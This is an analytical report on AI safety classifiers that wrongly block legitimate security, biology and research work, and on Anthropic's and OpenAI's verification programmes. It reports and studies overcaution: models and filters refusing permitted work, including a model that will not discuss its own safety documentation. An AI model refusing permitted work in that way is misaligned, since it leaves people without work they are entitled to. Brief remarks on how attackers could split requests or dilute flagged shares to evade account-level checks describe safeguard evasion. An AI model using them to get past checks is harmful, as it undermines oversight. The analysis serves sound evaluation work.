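One genuine report proves that a block can happen. If the report includes the exact prompt, others can reproduce the block, and Anthropic can use the prompt to correct the classifier. Reports can also reveal kinds of errors that no tester thought to look for, such as a model that won't discuss its own safety documentation.

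Counting reports doesn't give an error rate, because people choose what to post. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each send 200 requests a week, or two million in total. If safeguards wrongly block 0.01% of those requests, there are 200 blocks. Blocks this rare are surprising, so researchers post one in ten on social media, which makes 20 posts. If safeguards wrongly block 1%, there are 20,000 blocks, but researchers get used to them and post only one in a thousand, which also makes 20 posts. The same number of posts can therefore come from error rates that differ by a factor of 100.

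The preference for absurd examples also affects which kinds of block become public. A block on a question about a famous alignment paper attracts more attention than one on an unpublished experiment that only a specialist would recognise as harmless.

Reports of smooth use have the same weakness. Someone who sends 300 requests without a block can rule out a block rate above about 1% for requests like their own, but other people's requests could still be blocked much more often. Mowshowitz's experience suggests that a writer who covers AI can use Fable 5 with little trouble, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model blocks a researcher who spends the day testing jailbreaks.

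While the safeguard was hidden, individual reports couldn't even show that it had intervened, because affected users saw no notice and anyone who got a poor answer could blame the safeguard. The switch to visible blocks made useful reports possible, especially from API users, who get a reason for each refusal.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would start with requests from real work. For example, 40 alignment researchers could record everything they ask an AI model for two weeks, and the testers could draw 25 requests at random from each record. Random selection matters because volunteers who choose their own examples will remember the striking ones. Campbell and colleagues have already shown with the competition data that records of real work can be used this way. The testers should keep any attached papers and code, since the classifiers read those too.

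The sample needs several comparisons.

| Set of requests | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | Summarise a paper that quotes jailbreaks | Gives the block rate for these researchers |
| The same work without the harmful quotations | Summarise the paper with the jailbreaks removed | Shows whether the quotations cause the blocks |
| Matched work from other fields | Summarise an economics paper of the same length | Shows how often similar requests are blocked anyway |
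| Requests the policy forbids | Design a training pipeline for a rival frontier model | Shows whether the safeguard still works |

The wording around each request should be the same in every set. When Weidener and colleagues changed only the framing of 36 biology prompts, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0.6% to 86.7%. Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100%, so the effect of framing varies greatly between models.

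Each request should run five times over several days, because the same request may get different results and Anthropic can adjust a classifier at any time. The repeated prompts might look like distillation. If so, the distillation classifier would also start blocking the matched requests from other fields, which would reveal the problem.

Testers should use the API with the fallback switched off, so that every block returns an error with its category. They should log blocks by classifier (biology, cybersecurity, distillation or frontier development) and record the model's own refusals separately, as Wintermute and colleagues did for biology. A high rate from the biology classifier would suggest that quoted material is triggering it, which better training might fix. If the frontier-development classifier had a high rate, it would be unclear whether Anthropic intends to block that research.

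People who don't know which requests the safeguards blocked should judge whether Anthropic's policy allows each one. This would separate false positives from intended blocks of legitimate work. An AI model could sort the requests first, but people need to check its work. In the UK AISI's case study, a language model flagged some exchanges as sabotage of research, and human reviewers concluded that all of those flags were wrong.

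If 5% of 1,000 alignment requests were blocked, the true rate would lie between roughly 4% and 6.5%, assuming the requests were independent. But one person's requests tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between blocks on the same person's requests, the 1,000 requests would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the range would widen to between 2.5% and 7.5%. That range would still be narrow enough to distinguish a serious problem from a rare nuisance.

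A random sample of researchers could miss those most affected by safeguard errors. If one alignment researcher in 40 trains models from scratch, a sample of 40 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The testers should recruit a minimum number from each speciality and publish a separate error rate for each.

Running the test would cost about $2,500 at Fable 5's launch prices. That covers 1,000 alignment requests and 1,000 matched ones, each run five times for a total of 10,000 requests, averaging 20,000 tokens per request and 1,000 per answer. Recruiting researchers and checking the labels would cost far more.

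Anthropic could measure a rate without recruiting volunteers. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives, and its safeguards already assign a category to each block. It would only need to sort the requests by field and have people review a sample of the blocked ones. The records would leave out researchers who had stopped using Fable 5 for work that its safeguards kept blocking, so a test with volunteers would still be useful.

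## Heavy users and coding agents: how small rates add up over many requests

Biologists and penetration testers run into many blocks because of what they ask about. A programmer who uses an AI model all day can also run into more blocks than a casual user simply by sending more requests, even if the classifier is no more likely to block any one of them. Training the classifier on the programmer's field wouldn't remove this second effect.

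### The chance of at least one wrong block

Suppose every harmless request has the same chance *p* of a wrong block, and one block makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single request gets through with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* requests all get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong block is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's two-stage weapons filter would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With that rate as *p*, the formula gives these results.

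| Harmless requests | Chance of at least one wrong block | Expected number of wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 200 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

If a safeguard wrongly blocks one request in 2,000, someone who sends 20 requests a month will wait more than eight years, on average, for the first wrong block, while someone who sends 2,000 a week will get about one a week. Both lose the same share of their requests, and if a wrong block only means rewording a question, the heavy user has little reason to complain.

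### Errors that follow a person's work

Real errors are seldom independent. A classifier that mistakes a company's login code for an attack tool will probably make the same mistake tomorrow, when the same programmer opens the same files. Suppose 1,000 programmers each send 2,000 harmless requests a week, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the two million. Those errors could be spread at random across all the programmers, or they could all fall on ten whose code resembles something dangerous.

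| | Random errors | Errors tied to ten programmers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Programmers with no wrong block | 368 | 990 |
| Programmers with at least one | 632 | 10 |
| Wrong blocks per affected programmer | 1.6 | 100 |
| Error rate for someone who has already had a block | 0.05% | 5% |

With the average rate, the formula gives 63% as the share of programmers who see a block, which is right in the first case but far too high in the second. When error rates differ between equally active users, the formula always overestimates how many of them see a block, because more of the blocks fall on people who have already had one.

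Heavy use makes the concentration in the second case much more disruptive, but doesn't cause it. At a 5% error rate, a person who sends 20 requests a month gets one block a month, while each of the ten programmers gets 100 a week.

### From one step to a whole task

Coding agents turn almost anyone into a heavy user. A person gives one instruction, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, sending the result of each step back to the model as a new request. The classifiers check all of this text as well as the original instruction.

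If each step has a 0.05% chance of a wrong block and the steps are independent, the same formula gives a 200-step task a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block and a 1,000-step task a 39% chance. To keep the chance at 1% over 1,000 steps, the developer would need a rate of about 0.001% per step, fifty times lower.

Agents can also divide a job among helper agents. Ten helpers with 200 steps each take 2,000 steps in total, so there is a 63% chance that a block interrupts at least one helper. If the program that started them needs all ten results and its author didn't plan for a refusal, the whole job stops. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for companies that build on its models, warns that some customers may receive the error in the middle of an answer, which could leave an agent with an incomplete file.

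Steps within one task are not really independent either, because an agent usually sends the conversation so far with every new request, and a suspicious file in it can set off the classifier repeatedly. But if a block always ends the task, each halted task contains exactly one block. The share of tasks that halt is then the per-step rate times the average number of steps taken, whether or not the steps are independent. At 0.05% per step and an average of 190 steps, 9.5% of tasks halt.

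Falling back to a weaker model keeps a flagged task going. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Claude Code session flagged for cybersecurity stays on the weaker Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, as in the company's apps. But an agent may run for hours with nobody watching to switch it back. If each step of a 1,000-step session had an independent 0.05% chance (one in 2,000) of being flagged, and nobody switched back, Opus 4.8 would handle about 21% of all steps across many such sessions.

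Session length matters much less for a penetration tester. The same documentation says that offensive security work triggers the fallback "frequently, often on the first request", so Opus 4.8 may do the whole job.

### Codex and the February rerouting

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how these errors arise. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for the agent. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the company's first launch under its safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

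According to Mowshowitz's review *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, OpenAI monitors all requests in two stages, tracks a risk level for each account, and requires people who often use dual-use capabilities to verify their identity. The identity requirement depends on both how much people use the model and what they ask.

Within about a week, some users found an older model answering their requests. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one subscriber posted a log from 12 February that lists GPT-5.2 as the model that produced a reply. The subscriber had checked the logs because Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The problem later returned, even though the subscriber had verified their identity. A bug reportedly caused some of the February flags, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it.

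*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that told affected users to verify their identity to regain access to the newer model. The notice also promised to add notifications throughout Codex. So, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, users could at first receive weaker answers without knowing why.

Reports of wrong flags continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers, cites an April report from someone flagged during routine work on a user interface. OpenAI's staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation, which Cornelißen quotes, that "legitimate cybersecurity or unrelated activity can still trigger a safeguard."

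In July, a different part of Codex went wrong, the automatic reviewer that can approve or reject the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an update on 9 July made the reviewer treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the earlier version on 13 July because of "a prompting regression", according to its change log as quoted there. The quoted entry doesn't include the symptoms or the number of people affected.

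If Vaughan's description is right, the July errors were clustered in time. Uploading code is one of the most common steps in programming, so everyone who installed the update could have run into the fault within the same few days. An error rate averaged over the year would hardly show this cluster.

OpenAI gives only a loose estimate of the overall effect of its cybersecurity safeguards. For customers who build on its models, it expects the safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Because this is a share of traffic, not of users, it is consistent with both columns of the programmers' table.

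### When flags count against the account

Developers have good reason to look at an account's history, because an attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless, and the pattern may become visible only over many requests. Combining evidence helped the Tor detectors in the same way.

A hypothetical rule restricts an account after three flags in a week. The classifier flags 20% of an attacker's requests and 0.05% of everyone else's, and flags are independent.

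| Account | Requests a week | Chance of a restriction that week |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 20 | 79% |
| Casual user | 20 | About 1 in 7 million |
| Heavy user | 5,000 | 46% |
| 500 casual users on one company account | 10,000 | 88% |

The rule separates attackers from casual users very well, even though the classifier misses four in five of the attacker's requests. But it also restricts almost half of the heavy users each week. The company has no heavy users, but it fares worst because the rule treats its 500 employees as one very active person.

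A limit on the share of flagged requests would spare the heavy user and the company, because 0.05% of their requests are flagged, compared with 20% of the attacker's. Attackers could lower their share by sending thousands of questions about recipes. A developer could require both a minimum count and a minimum share of flagged requests before acting, which would at least make the attacker's task more expensive.

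In June 2026, OpenAI's help pages described a safeguard for accounts with many recent requests that its systems had flagged as risky in cybersecurity or biology. Every request from such an account to certain GPT-5.6 models could get extra checks, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so work in one could slow down the other. New flags could extend the checks, and marking an answer as a mistake didn't immediately end them. A security analyst whose normal work kept raising flags could therefore have stayed under the checks indefinitely, even when drafting an email.

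By late July, OpenAI had removed the passage about account-level checks from its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. It is unclear from the new wording whether the practice continues.

The consequences can be more serious for companies that build on OpenAI's models. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most capable cybersecurity models. It refers to a seven-day period and lets customers ask support to restore access sooner. A whole organisation can lose access if it hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict a single user instead, after human review and warnings. In the invented example, identifiers would let OpenAI treat the company as 500 casual users, each with a negligible chance of being restricted. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds,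 so outsiders can't calculate the real chances.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may restrict or block individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

An account's history could also help a heavy user. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is trying to reduce wrong blocks partly by considering "account trust signals". If years of harmless requests count as such a signal, a long-standing customer might face fewer errors than a newcomer. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation also describes the fallback on security work as expected behaviour and "not an account flag".

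### Bans for taking gadgets apart

In the autumn of 2026, a free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to use Claude Code or Codex to work out how a household device's software functions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who removed advertising from smart televisions and revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. Then Claude Code began to refuse such requests, and OpenAI warned, restricted or banned some Codex users for "cyber abuse".

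*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) dates the first report of a ban to 12 October, when a user said OpenAI had closed a four-year-old account. On 23 October, a user who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban and put the loss at about $500. A third developer received a warning after asking Codex to review the security of their own code.

An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied publicly on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was working on a fix. By that account, most of the blocks were false positives. Anthropic, by contrast, intends to block the analysis of compiled software on its Fable models, so the same hobbyist would be blocked there on purpose. Cornelißen mentions Claude Code users who complained of false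 alarms while working on a driver for their own 3D printer or on an old computer game. At least some of those blocks stopped legitimate work but weren't false positives, because Anthropic's policy intended them.

Agents may help explain why hobbyists ran into penalties that seem meant for persistent attackers. Someone who asks an agent to remove the advertisements from a television makes one request, but the agent may take hundreds of steps, all on the same software. If the classifier tends to flag work on that software, a weekend project could produce more flags than a professional used to get in months of typing questions by hand. OpenAI hasn't said whether this happened, and one request that looked serious might have been enough for a ban.

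Other users report warnings with no visible link to security. One, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, says they had used Codex only to write web pages. Another, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, says they never learned which prompt had caused the warning, so they didn't know what to avoid. Outsiders can't check either story. But if a warning doesn't identify the request that triggered it, a correlated error is likely to recur, because an innocent programmer will carry on with the same work.

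Some heavy users suspect that the volume of their work counts against them. In *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a user speculates that parallel sessions and very high consumption may resemble the behaviour of people who resell access. An undated incident record on OpenAI's status site slightly supports this idea. OpenAI's anti-abuse and anti-fraud systems had wrongly restricted usage on some Codex accounts, whose owners noticed their allowances running out too fast. The company wrote that the impact "appears limited", but didn't give a number or explain why its systems had picked those accounts. People who rarely approach their limits would hardly have noticed, so the complaints probably came mostly from heavy users whatever the cause.

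### Missing figures by level of use

OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted in the October episode or whether the banned users will get them back, according to VPNLab.io. It also doesn't appear to publish how many appeals against cybersecurity restrictions succeed. That figure would help, but it would leave out wrongly banned users who open a new account or move to another company instead of appealing. Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted by VPNLab.io, is buying hardware to run open models himself because the large companies' rules can change without warning.

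No AI company appears to publish figures on wrongly blocked requests per user or by level of use. Anthropic came closest in June, when it estimated how many organisations Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect, but that wasn't an error rate.

A developer could fill the gap with a table that groups users by whether they send roughly 20, 200 or 2,000 requests a month and gives the share of each group with at least one wrong block, based on human review of a sample of blocks. If the average error rate were 0.05% and errors fell randomly across requests, about 63% of the most active group would be affected, and a lower overall rate would help nearly all of them. If the table showed 1% instead, most heavy users would have no wrong blocks, and the developer should find out what the few affected users are working on.

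## Anthropic's verification programmes for security and biology

When a filter can't distinguish a penetration tester's requests from an attacker's, the developer can verify users' identities and loosen the filter for the tester. Anthropic does this through two trusted-access schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Applicants identify themselves and describe their work, and Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

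Both programmes cover Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. An approved user therefore has to choose Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, instead.

Falling back from Fable to Opus may not help penetration testers without approval, because Opus also has a cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's July 2026 help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, both model families by default block requests to exploit vulnerabilities or develop attack tools.

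### Three tiers for security work

In early December 2026, the help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
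| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government. No tier permits destroying data on a large scale, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), extortion or any request with a stated malicious intent.

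Individuals prove their identity with a physical passport or similar photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own team must also show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm must provide one proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

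Anthropic also sets security requirements for applicants, presumably because anyone who took over an approved account would get the looser safeguards too. Defense Access requires a second login factor and access keys that expire within a week. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

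Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Penetration testers may find this hard to accept, since their sessions can contain a client's passwords and details of unfixed security flaws.

By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, usually for a "managed service". In this arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished, reviewed results. Anthropic aims to decide on this second approval in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access first, the two targets add up to about three weeks.

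### From one level to three

The programme began in April 2026 with a single level of access on Opus and Sonnet. Approval unblocked high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited work such as writing ransomware. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

Access to Mythos came through a separate scheme, Project Glasswing, for selected organisations such as infrastructure providers and maintainers of important open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* set out plans to extend the verification programme so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. The October reform did this by adding Mythos 5.1 to all three tiers. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days for any application. Anthropic later replaced this with the separate targets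 in the table. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

Individual defenders gained a lot from the reform. A bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for a small group of organisations in June. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 was better at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, scoring 89.6% against 81.3%.

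The reform may have reduced what penetration testers who work alone can do with new models. Anthropic's approval email to an applicant at the company Fintable on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), listed "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" among the newly unblocked activities. Since October, penetration testing has required Red Team Access, which individuals can't get.

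Organisations with red teams may have gained the most. The September email kept a block on command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an intruder uses to send orders to hacked machines. Red teams often need such servers to imitate a real attack. Command-and-control infrastructure is not on the December list of activities that Anthropic bans in every tier, and Red Team Access explicitly permits imitating attackers and building offensive tools. This suggests that approved teams can now do some previously prohibited work, although the list isn't explicit about this.

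### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Professional biologists waited longer for a comparable scheme. In August, two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic promised "trusted access pathways" for researchers. On 1 September, it said it had set up the programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment soon. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide to the new models by the company IntuitionLabs, still described the programme as invite-only on 5 September. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply.

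In its summary, Anthropic says the programme is open to "life science professionals" and promises "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". Approval therefore relaxes the biology filter without removing it. The programme matters most to people in virology, toxicology and molecular design, fields that stayed blocked after the August update to Fable 5's filter.

A scientist may gain more from the looser filter than from the stronger model. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For users without approval, Opus 5.5 would presumably do much worse on any part of this work that its filter blocks.

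In the same set of results, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The size of the gap depends on how many of the tasks involve restricted biology, so a difference of 0.7 percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that scientists hardly need the programme.

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (27 August 2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. A virologist with one of these subscriptions still needs approval to get past the biology filter.

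The programmes are also separate, so approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology filter in place. A team that tests the security of laboratory equipment might have to apply to both. Neither programme is designed for AI researchers whose work sets off the filters against distillation or frontier model development.

### How much work stays blocked

A tier helps only the people who are in it. Let *c*, the coverage, be the share of a group's legitimate requests that come from approved users. Let *i* be the share of those requests that the safeguards block, and *o* the share they block for the rest of the group. The weighted sum from the first section then gives the share of the whole group's work that stays blocked:

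group rate = c × i + (1 − c) × o

Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage is 40%, the safeguards block 20% of requests inside the tier, and they block 90% outside it:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62

The tier has reduced the share of the group's work that is blocked from 90% to 62%. Approved users can now do most of their work, but people outside the tier account for 54 of the remaining 62 percentage points. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

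| Change | Group's work still blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| The safeguards never block an approved user | 54% |
| Coverage doubles to 80% | 34% |
| The default rate halves to 45% | 35% |

Perfecting the service for approved users helps the group much less than approving more people or improving the filter that everyone else faces. A developer will hear mostly about approved users' problems, though, because these users have a contact and a form for reporting wrong blocks.

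Coverage can mean a share of requests or a share of people. If 40% of the specialists have access but send 70% of the group's requests, 41% of all the group's requests are blocked, while the average specialist has 62% of their requests blocked. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

### Blocks outside and inside the tier

The default rate is the best documented of the three terms, at least for core work in a restricted field. Anthropic intends Fable to block exploit writing and professional virology, so the rate for those tasks should be close to 100%, though it is lower over a specialist's whole working week.

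Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work inside the tier is still sometimes blocked, but it doesn't appear to have published a rate. The September approval email warns that approved users "may occasionally encounter blocks on legitimate work" and links to a form for reporting them. Its December page has a similar warning for all three tiers.

Some of these blocks are intended. The email limits the approval to the uses described in the application, so a company that described bug hunting and later takes up red teaming may go beyond what Anthropic approved, and Anthropic can then withdraw or narrow its approval. An applicant who describes the work too narrowly could therefore often have legitimate work blocked even if the filter makes no mistakes.

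Others come from how accounts are set up. According to the email, approval applies to a single Anthropic organisation, meaning one account structure, and doesn't carry over to an employee's personal workspace. On Enterprise and API plans, an administrator also has to assign the access to particular roles or workspaces. Until then, staff of an approved company face the same filter as everybody else and count as outside the tier in the formula.

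Several companies have publicly reported successful applications. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, announced that it had gained verified access to Claude's dual-use abilities. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that the security company ArmorCode had been accepted and that its research and engineering teams would use the access. Secure.com's announcement, *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, came with a report on how the wider industry uses the programme.

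These approvals show that established security companies can get approved. They are weak evidence about how often companies in the tier are still blocked, because a company announces its acceptance before it has had much time to run into blocks. Security vendors also have a commercial reason to advertise Anthropic's approval but not a rejection.

### From specialist to approved user

Anthropic doesn't appear to publish how many people have applied to either programme or how many it has approved. It does say that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

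An approval rate alone would say little about coverage, because specialists can drop out at several stages. Suppose that 80% of a group is eligible, 70% of those people apply, Anthropic approves 90% of the applicants, and 80% of those approved have the access switched on where they work. If everyone sends the same number of requests, coverage is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

Anthropic could truthfully report approving nine in ten applicants while six in ten specialists remained outside the tier. Approving all eligible applicants would raise the share of specialists in the tier to 45%, and persuading every eligible person to apply would raise it to 58%.

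Wrong rejections are still serious for the people affected. In July, Anthropic wrote that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form. According to the December page, rejected applicants can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. With the invented block rates, a tester who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a month would have 200 blocked if approved and 900 if rejected, so one reviewer's mistake would cause that person 700 extra blocks a month.

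Delay has a similar effect, since an applicant's requests stay at the default rate during the review. A tester who discovers the block at the start of a two-week job will probably finish the job before getting Red Team Access. In the meantime, Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier if they qualify for it, which helps with analysing malware but not with writing the exploit the client is paying for.

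The required evidence favours people with a public record. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's, which is awkward for bug hunters known by a pseudonym. Much security work is confidential, so a good tester may have years of experience but nothing public to show for it. Anthropic partly allows for this by accepting redacted test reports from company teams, and redacted reports or client references from smaller firms.

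Other applicants may fail for reasons unrelated to their skill. In the early October version of its help page, Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether the laws an applicant operates under could force it to hand over access. A hospital's security team could therefore find it harder to get approved than a team doing identical work in another country.

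Applying also takes effort, and people who use more than one company's models have to apply more than once. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes the steps he took to apply to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in a similar one at OpenAI.

Anthropic has good reasons not to aim for full coverage, since each approved account is another that criminals can steal or a dishonest employee can misuse. If Anthropic approved 10,000 accounts and criminals stole one in 1,000 each year, they would gain ten accounts with loosened safeguards. Strict login rules and seat limits keep that number down.

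The limits are a problem for large teams, however. Suppose a firm has 200 penetration testers and ten administrators who do no testing. On the API platform, each administrator takes up one of the 75 Red Team seats, which leaves 65 seats, enough for 32.5% of the testers. With the same block rates as before, 67% of the testers' work stays blocked. If the firm adds a 76th person by mistake, every workspace loses access until someone corrects the error.

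### Who is left out

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, whatever their skill. A freelance penetration tester with a registered company could apply as an organisation, but small firms without public proof need at least two certified testers, so someone who works alone would need an accreditation or a CVE credit in the company's name.

Counting such people as covered would overstate how much the programme helps them. Suppose 10% of penetration testers' requests come from people with Red Team Access, and the safeguards block 10% of those requests. Another 30% come from people with Defense Access, and the safeguards block 70% of those because the tier doesn't cover these testers' main work. The remaining 60% come from people with no access, and the safeguards block the usual 90%. Coverage is still 40%, but the safeguards block 76% of the group's requests instead of 62%.

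Students also have limited access. The programme excludes Anthropic's free plan, and a paying student can apply only for Defense Access. That would suit the defenders in the college competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, but not someone learning penetration testing. A university can apply as an organisation, and if it has a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user on the plan. Students who want to practise attacks need their university to obtain Red Team Access and include them in the testing team named in its application.

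The largest group outside the programme may be people who need it only occasionally. A programmer who must prove that a bug is dangerous once a month may not know the programme exists, or may not think avoiding a few blocked requests is worth an identity check. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require the programme, which is true for most programmers most of the time.

Occasional users can greatly lower coverage because there are so many of them. In this invented example, full-time testers and ordinary developers send equal numbers of legitimate requests that the default filter would block.

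| | Full-time testers | Ordinary developers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Such requests per person each month | 200 | 2 |
| Total requests | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of people with access | 80% | 1% |
| Requests from people with access | 160,000 | 2,000 |

Four in five professionals have access, but the programme covers only about 40% of the blocked requests. Most of the remaining blocks affect developers who have two requests blocked a month and little reason to apply. A faster review or a higher tier would barely help them, but a more accurate default filter would help all of them without an application.

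## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the limits of identity checks

OpenAI launched its verification programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic had one. On the same day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, along with the filters that sent some programmers to an older model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could be a programmer who wants to fix the code or an attacker who wants to break into a system that runs it. Because restrictions based on the request alone had hindered legitimate work, OpenAI proposed to also consider who was asking.

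### From an identity check to separate models

At first, individuals could pass an automated identity check to reduce interruptions, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI announced an expansion to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published an exact count since. Tarre reported that companies could apply for a whole team (*OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026).

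The April expansion also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. It could analyse compiled software, a task Anthropic blocks on its Fable models. Before the expansion, most verified users had only a looser filter around the ordinary model, and the model itself could still refuse requests.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and similar work. GPT-6 Astra followed the next month. It was the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited the model's use for advanced security work to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*,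 2026).

Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that on 5 November OpenAI released a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research.

| Access | Intended work | Models in early November |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Astra, for a growing number of organisations and individual researchers |
| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | GPT-5.6-Cyber, opening to everyone in the tier; GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers at first |

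### The same request with and without access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the same model responds to unverified and verified users who ask for a working demonstration of a published flaw in popular web software. The unverified user got either a notice that the chat had been flagged or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For the verified user, the model wrote a vulnerable test server, the exploit and the instructions.

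The next request was to run the exploit against a live server at a given address. GPT-5.5 declined, even with Trusted Access, and offered a way to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model for specialised work, built the attack and tested it on a practice server. The request didn't show whether the user had permission to attack the live server. OpenAI had evidence about the user's identity and work, but still had to rely on the user's promise to stay within the law and the client's instructions.

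### How far refusals fall

The best figures come from an internal test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test measures how often models respond to requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
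| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
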